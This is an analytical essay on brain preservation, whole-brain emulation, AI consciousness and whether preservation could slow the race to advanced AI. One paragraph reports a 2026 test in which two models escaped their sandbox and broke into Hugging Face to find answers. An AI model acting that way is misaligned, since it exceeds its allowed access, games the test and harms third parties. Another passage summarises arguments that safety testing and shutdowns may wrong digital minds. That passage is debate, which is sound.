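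On the total view, the hospital should give the computer to a new mind if it would be slightly happier or cheaper to run than the patient, ignoring side effects such as the daughter's grief. On the person-affecting view, not creating the new mind wrongs nobody, while the patient loses a life they wanted if they aren't revived. The person-affecting argument also depends on Zeleznikow-Johnston's definition of death. If preserved patients are still alive in the sense that matters, reviving one is like treating someone in a coma. If they died in the hospice, a person-affecting theorist first has to decide whether we can still benefit the dead.

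The two views also react differently to doubts about the emulation itself:

| If the emulation is | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious and the patient | Valuable, but no more so than an equally happy new mind | A benefit to the patient that a new mind cannot replace |
| Conscious but someone else | Just as valuable | Little reason to create it |
| Not conscious | No welfare of its own | No benefit to the patient |

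Someone with a total view can therefore ignore the dispute about identity and worry only about whether the emulation would be conscious. Most of the people Zeleznikow-Johnston hopes to persuade would also need to believe that it would be the same person as the original.

### What carries over to AI

In his interviews with Salon, Clearer Thinking and Let's Talk SciComm, Zeleznikow-Johnston takes no position on whether today's AI systems are conscious, whether they can be harmed or benefited, or what we would owe them if they can. He may have done so elsewhere. The show notes for a 2024 podcast, *To sidestep death, preserve your connectome, with Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston*, link to the advisers of Conscium, a company interested in machine consciousness. Any comparison between an emulation and a language model has to come from the theories rather than from him.

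For a functionalist, the comparison strongly favours the emulation. We have excellent reason to think that the patient was conscious, and an accurate emulation has the same causal organisation, so that evidence also applies to the emulation. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents reasoned this way, writing that similarity to structures known to have a mental life "favors WBE" (whole-brain emulation).

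A language model has no such original. It learned to produce human-like text, including text about feelings. Its architecture differs greatly from a brain's, and has nothing that closely corresponds to the brain's arousal systems or to the loops between thalamus and cortex, which many theories treat as central to consciousness. A functionalist therefore has to ask whether the model has the right organisation at all. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) reports that Chalmers, who thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, told an AI conference that language models lacked too many of the potential requirements for consciousness.

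That was a judgement about much earlier models, and opinion has shifted since. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argues that it is "no longer tenable" to dismiss the possibility that leading AI systems are conscious. Its evidence includes open-ended conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which turned to consciousness. Such conversations are weak evidence by themselves, for the same reason the emulation's answer to the daughter was. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that no one, including the experts, knows whether AI systems are conscious. He notes that Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

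The emulation's advantage over a language model also disappears if functionalism is false. Under integrated information theory, for example, both would probably feel nothing if they ran on the same ordinary chips, however closely the emulation copied a brain.

The emulation's second, more practical advantage is that its carers would know a lot about what was good for the patient. With a language model, it is hard even to say who the subject would be. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Robert Long, who founded the research group Eleos AI, covers the question of whether any consciousness would exist in the underlying model or somewhere else. Eleos works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* sceptically compares this to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky.

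We may have to decide how to treat AI systems long before any patient is revived as an emulation. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other experts about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 20% that someone would create one by 2030, and 65% that someone would do so by 2100. The median probability that the first would be a machine-learning system was 50%, compared with 15% for a brain simulation. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important.

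### Making an emulation safe

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making such minds safe could easily wrong them. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that fit human values. Their main example is Emma, a fictional emulation built by a company from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests Emma by deceiving her into thinking she has escaped, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. It also induces fear to train away unwanted thoughts and deletes many copies of her. One stage lasts about ten million years of Emma's subjective time and less than two years of ours. The engineers find that she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just had a nap after a nice holiday.

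Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs, including wrongful destruction, deception, exploitation and confinement. They argue that the company couldn't excuse these wrongs by giving Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall, just as a past favour to a colleague doesn't excuse stealing $1,000 from her. A pleasant life for the final Emma also wouldn't help the copies that the company deleted. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for such a life anyway, since most shoppers don't pay extra for meat from animals that lived well. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, but they want developers to delay such systems until these problems are resolved. They extend the argument to advanced successors of today's language models, if those merit moral concern.

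Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about whether AI safety conflicts with the welfare of digital minds. Some thought that well-aligned systems would need less coercive control, and that tools for seeing inside a model could help with both safety and welfare. Others thought that monitoring and shutdowns could harm digital minds, or that protecting those minds would make AI harder to control.

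The cancer patient would escape much of Emma's treatment, because nobody would be building the emulation to sell its labour. But a team emulating the patient might still have to run faulty versions, correct them and start again, as Emma's engineers do. Her first versions are barely coherent, and later ones pass through states like dreaming or psychosis while the engineers adjust her settings. On Zeleznikow-Johnston's account, it would be unclear whether the patient's faulty versions could suffer, and stopping one might count as killing off a branch. The patient could at least consent to these runs before dying and say when the team should give up, whereas Emma had no earlier life in which anyone could have asked her.

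## Brain preservation as a reason not to race to advanced AI

A woman with an incurable lung disease and a few years to live might want AI companies to move as fast as they can, because she believes that only advanced AI could find a treatment in time. If they took ten extra years to make their systems safe, she would die before they finished.

Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote about this kind of reasoning in *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*, an essay for his newsletter. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The essay dates from August 2026 or soon after, since it opens with a post from that month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that it would be possible to cure most human disease in five to ten years. The Cryonics Society, which is sympathetic to the idea, calls the essay "speculative commentary, not a research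 result".

### From fear of death to a slower race

About 170,000 people die each day, or over 60 million a year. If AI could cure most diseases, bringing the cures forward by a year would save tens of millions of people. Zeleznikow-Johnston says that AI curing most diseases is a big assumption, but he thinks anyone who accepts it has a serious case for developing AI quickly. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as writing that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths.

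Racing also leaves less time to make sure that AI systems have the goals their developers intended. His example is a July 2026 test at OpenAI that scored two models on finding and exploiting software flaws. The models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face to look for the answers. A similar failure in a system more intelligent than humans could permanently take control away from people, or kill them.

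Zeleznikow-Johnston uses *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in February 2026, to show how much risk a mortal person might accept. In its simplest model, a person has 40 years left without AI and about 1,400 years if superintelligence arrives and goes well. Racing gives the longer expected life as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 42 years. Zeleznikow-Johnston notes that Bostrom explores this argument without endorsing faster AI development as a policy.

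Such a large gamble looks good only because the alternative is certain death. Zeleznikow-Johnston proposes brain preservation as another alternative. If doctors could preserve the woman's brain well when she died, she would not need the cure to arrive in her lifetime, and she could accept developers taking their time.

Zeleznikow-Johnston complains that Bostrom's paper sets preservation and uploading aside as "arcane". Neither man has published a version of the simple model that includes them, but they are easy to add. If someone who waits also has a 25% chance of revival into a 1,400-year life, waiting is worth 40 + 350 = 390 years, and the highest acceptable risk of annihilation falls from 97% to 72%. With a 40% chance of revival, it falls to 57%. These are large reductions, but someone who cares only about their own expected lifespan would still accept a terrible risk.

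### A worked example with invented numbers

The dying woman's own choice is less extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 0.2 risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 0.6 probability of a cure in time. Waiting carries no such risk but has a 0.3 probability of a cure in time.

Without preservation, she survives with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the companies race and 0.30 if they wait, so she should want them to race.

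Now suppose that preservation would lead to her revival with probability *q* if no cure came in time, and that a catastrophe would destroy preserved people along with everyone else. Her chance of survival is 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4*q*) with racing and 0.3 + 0.7*q* with waiting. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.47. The last column of the table shows the risk of catastrophe above which she should prefer to wait.

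| Chance of revival (*q*) | Survival if they race | Survival if they wait | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 32% |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 24% |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 14% |

The middle rows are close to the two survey medians Zeleznikow-Johnston cites, about 25% from physicians and 40% from neuroscientists. At either figure she should still prefer the race, though by much less than before. Her real chance of revival is probably lower than these figures, because both surveys assumed ideal preservation and left out practical obstacles, such as a team arriving too late. If she also thinks an emulation would be someone else, she can count only the chance of biological restoration.

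Zeleznikow-Johnston expects the estimates to rise. Researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within five years, and he thinks better ways of checking preservation quality would narrow the gap between ideal cases and real patients.

He also argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to soon have godlike power over biology should not think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. This is his best point, because it means the people with the strongest reason to race should also put *q* highest. In Bostrom's model, someone who is 90% sure of revival should accept a risk of only about 7%. However, the argument works only for well-preserved brains. If the structure that held a memory decayed before the fixative reached it, greater intelligence might not bring it back.

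The example also leaves out everyone who is not dying. A healthy 30-year-old with a 95% chance of living until a slower cure arrives already does better by waiting, since racing offers at most 80%. Preservation could change the minds of the old and the sick, who gain much more from speed than younger people do, though both face the same risk of catastrophe.

### Whether fear of death drives the race

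Zeleznikow-Johnston himself raises the objection that brain preservation won't slow AI companies down if they are racing for reasons other than abolishing death. He doubts that abolishing death is the main motive at the leading companies, whose heads are middle-aged and have decades of ordinary life expectancy left. He finds money and power much more plausible motives.

He replies that fear of death matters even if it is only a justification the companies could give. "We can't slow down, people are dying" is easier to defend in public than a wish to control the most powerful technology ever built, and he suspects it would also work better than most other arguments against slowing down. Politicians and voters would have less reason to accept that argument if dying people had a credible alternative.

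This claim is more modest than the essay's title suggests. Preservation would weaken one argument for speed, but companies could still appeal to economic growth or to the danger of a rival building advanced AI first. Preservation would also have to be cheap, widely available and trusted before a politician could offer it as an answer to the woman with lung disease. Zeleznikow-Johnston wants it to get much more funding, and says that a negligible fraction of the investment in Anthropic or OpenAI would be enough for it to "do its part". He offers no evidence that people with access to preservation become more patient about AI.

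Someone could find preservation comforting and still want AI as soon as possible, especially if they expect AI to do the reviving. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, a post about the preservation company Nectome, describes how unfortunate it would be to die just before AI brings near-immortality. Its author wonders whether a 90-year-old grandmother will live long enough, and presents preservation as a way to avoid losing people like her.

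### People who expect to live in 2150

A year earlier, in his August 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking, Zeleznikow-Johnston had expressed a broader hope that if people thought they had a good chance of being alive in 2150 or 2200, they would take more seriously the problems that could affect those years, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He said that the distant future feels unreal to most people, and that both its best and its worst possibilities seem too strange to plan for.

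The title of his book expresses the other half of this hope, that future people will care about those who were preserved. Preserved people need later generations to be both able and willing to revive them, so they have a selfish reason to leave behind a world that is rich, peaceful and grateful to its ancestors.

The same reasoning applies to AI, because a preserved person loses everything in a catastrophe that destroys the storage facility or the civilisation around it. But his hope is untested, and expecting to be alive for a problem does not always make people act on it. Many people neglect problems that will arise well within their normal lifespan, and a 25% chance of waking up in 2150 may feel less real to them than their own old age.

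### What AI could do for emulation

AI could also change the prospects for reviving a preserved person. In the same interview, Greenberg asked whether AI researchers expect emulation sooner because they think AI will transform brain science. Zeleznikow-Johnston agreed and called AI "a force multiplier for all research", but he declined to be "pinned down" to an estimate more exact than the next century or so.

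In the 2026 essay he adds that using AI to help upload a well-preserved person seems to him considerably easier than using it to reverse ageing in a living body. If he is right, an AI that could have cured old age could probably also revive the woman.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, gives reasons to expect a delay even with superintelligent help. AI could make tracing neurons through the images almost free, but much of the remaining work is physical:

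- Researchers would need 3–12 months to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change, partly because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature.
- Testing the method on mice would take another 2–4 months.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take 2–4 months more, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

The analysis concludes that emulation would probably arrive years rather than months after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It also quotes Schons, who guesses that without help from such AI, the first human model might arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, and that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

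A preserved patient can wait through these delays, and she has good reason to let others go first. Rushing could harm her, because a team might slice and scan her brain and only then discover that it had failed to record some important molecule. The first models might also be unable to learn, because most current work leaves out the slow changes in synapses that support new memories. According to the analysis, getting the rules for these changes slightly wrong could alter a person's learning, emotions and personality, as long-term drug use does.

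### Whether emulations could make AI safer

Some people hope that emulated humans could help with the dangers of AI. Developers might copy a few trustworthy people and run the copies at high speed during a crisis, or gradually enhance one of them into a superintelligence that kept human values.

The 2026 analysis finds little support for these hopes. One emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000–40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, and would cost $20,000–80,000 an hour to run at up to about five times human speed. Hiring the biological person would cost tens to hundreds of times less for the same amount of thinking, and an AI system would be cheaper still. AGI would probably come first, so emulations would arrive too late to help and would have to compete with better AI systems.

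It also gives reasons to doubt that emulations would be especially trustworthy. Small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, so enhancing an emulation could easily change the values that made it attractive. Developers can already inspect a language model's internals in great detail, and they can study human values by talking to living people. The main exception would be a long international halt to AI development, which would give emulation time to catch up, though the analysis describes this as unlikely.

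A patient wants to live again and doesn't need to outperform a machine, so the argument about competition matters little to them. But the running cost does matter, because at the prices above, a year of life at normal speed would cost about $175 million to $700 million. Computing would have to become thousands of times cheaper before ordinary people could afford revival by this route.

### Whether emulation research could make AI more dangerous

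*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* starts from a more optimistic view of a finished emulation, which could be very helpful because it would begin with human values. The danger comes from the research needed to build one. Scientists would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of a neuron or of how a piece of cortex learns. AI companies could train these parts into more capable systems long before anyone could emulate a whole person.

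Copying enough of a brain to be useful is easier than copying everything that makes someone humane. On this argument, a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make things worse by adding abilities that did not come from a human brain. Secrecy is unlikely to help, because the work is too large for one isolated group.

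Companies are already looking for such ideas. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a start-up building brain-inspired models meant to use much less power than today's. The post about harm quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists as wanting to discover "the core algorithm" of the brain.

The analysis of the AI transition estimates a much smaller effect. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and a $100 million investment in emulation would be a small part of neuroscience, so it would be expected to bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This estimate is reassuring about modest projects but less informative about a project that comes close to succeeding, because it is based on a period when nobody was near an emulation.

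Some replies to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defend particular kinds of research. One builds on Steven Byrnes's 2023 argument that mapping the brain's connections could help AI safety. Thousands of studies have already examined the cortex, where much human learning takes place, and a map of connections is a snapshot that shows little about how learning happens. The brain's innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons outside the cortex. Scientists characterise only about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate it would take centuries to characterise them all. A whole-brain map could speed up this work and help researchers give AI systems similarly good motives.

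Another respondent, interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive preserved people, doubts that the research will help AI capabilities much and expects most of it to happen after the major transitions in AI, if humanity survives them. A third argues that emulation would be the safest path after a ban on AGI, since researchers could test each stage on animals. The post's author replies that emulation research is itself AGI research and would undermine the ban.

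These concerns don't count against preserving the woman with lung disease. A fixed brain in storage gives AI companies nothing to copy, and society could preserve people now while postponing emulation until AI is safe. But Zeleznikow-Johnston needs people to believe in revival before they will agree to wait, and he hopes that uploads of a fly, then a mouse and perhaps a dog will help persuade them. If the warning about partial emulations is right, those demonstrations could speed up the race that preservation is supposed to slow. Decoding a memory from a preserved brain looks like a safer way to make the case, because researchers could show what an animal had learned without reproducing how it learns.
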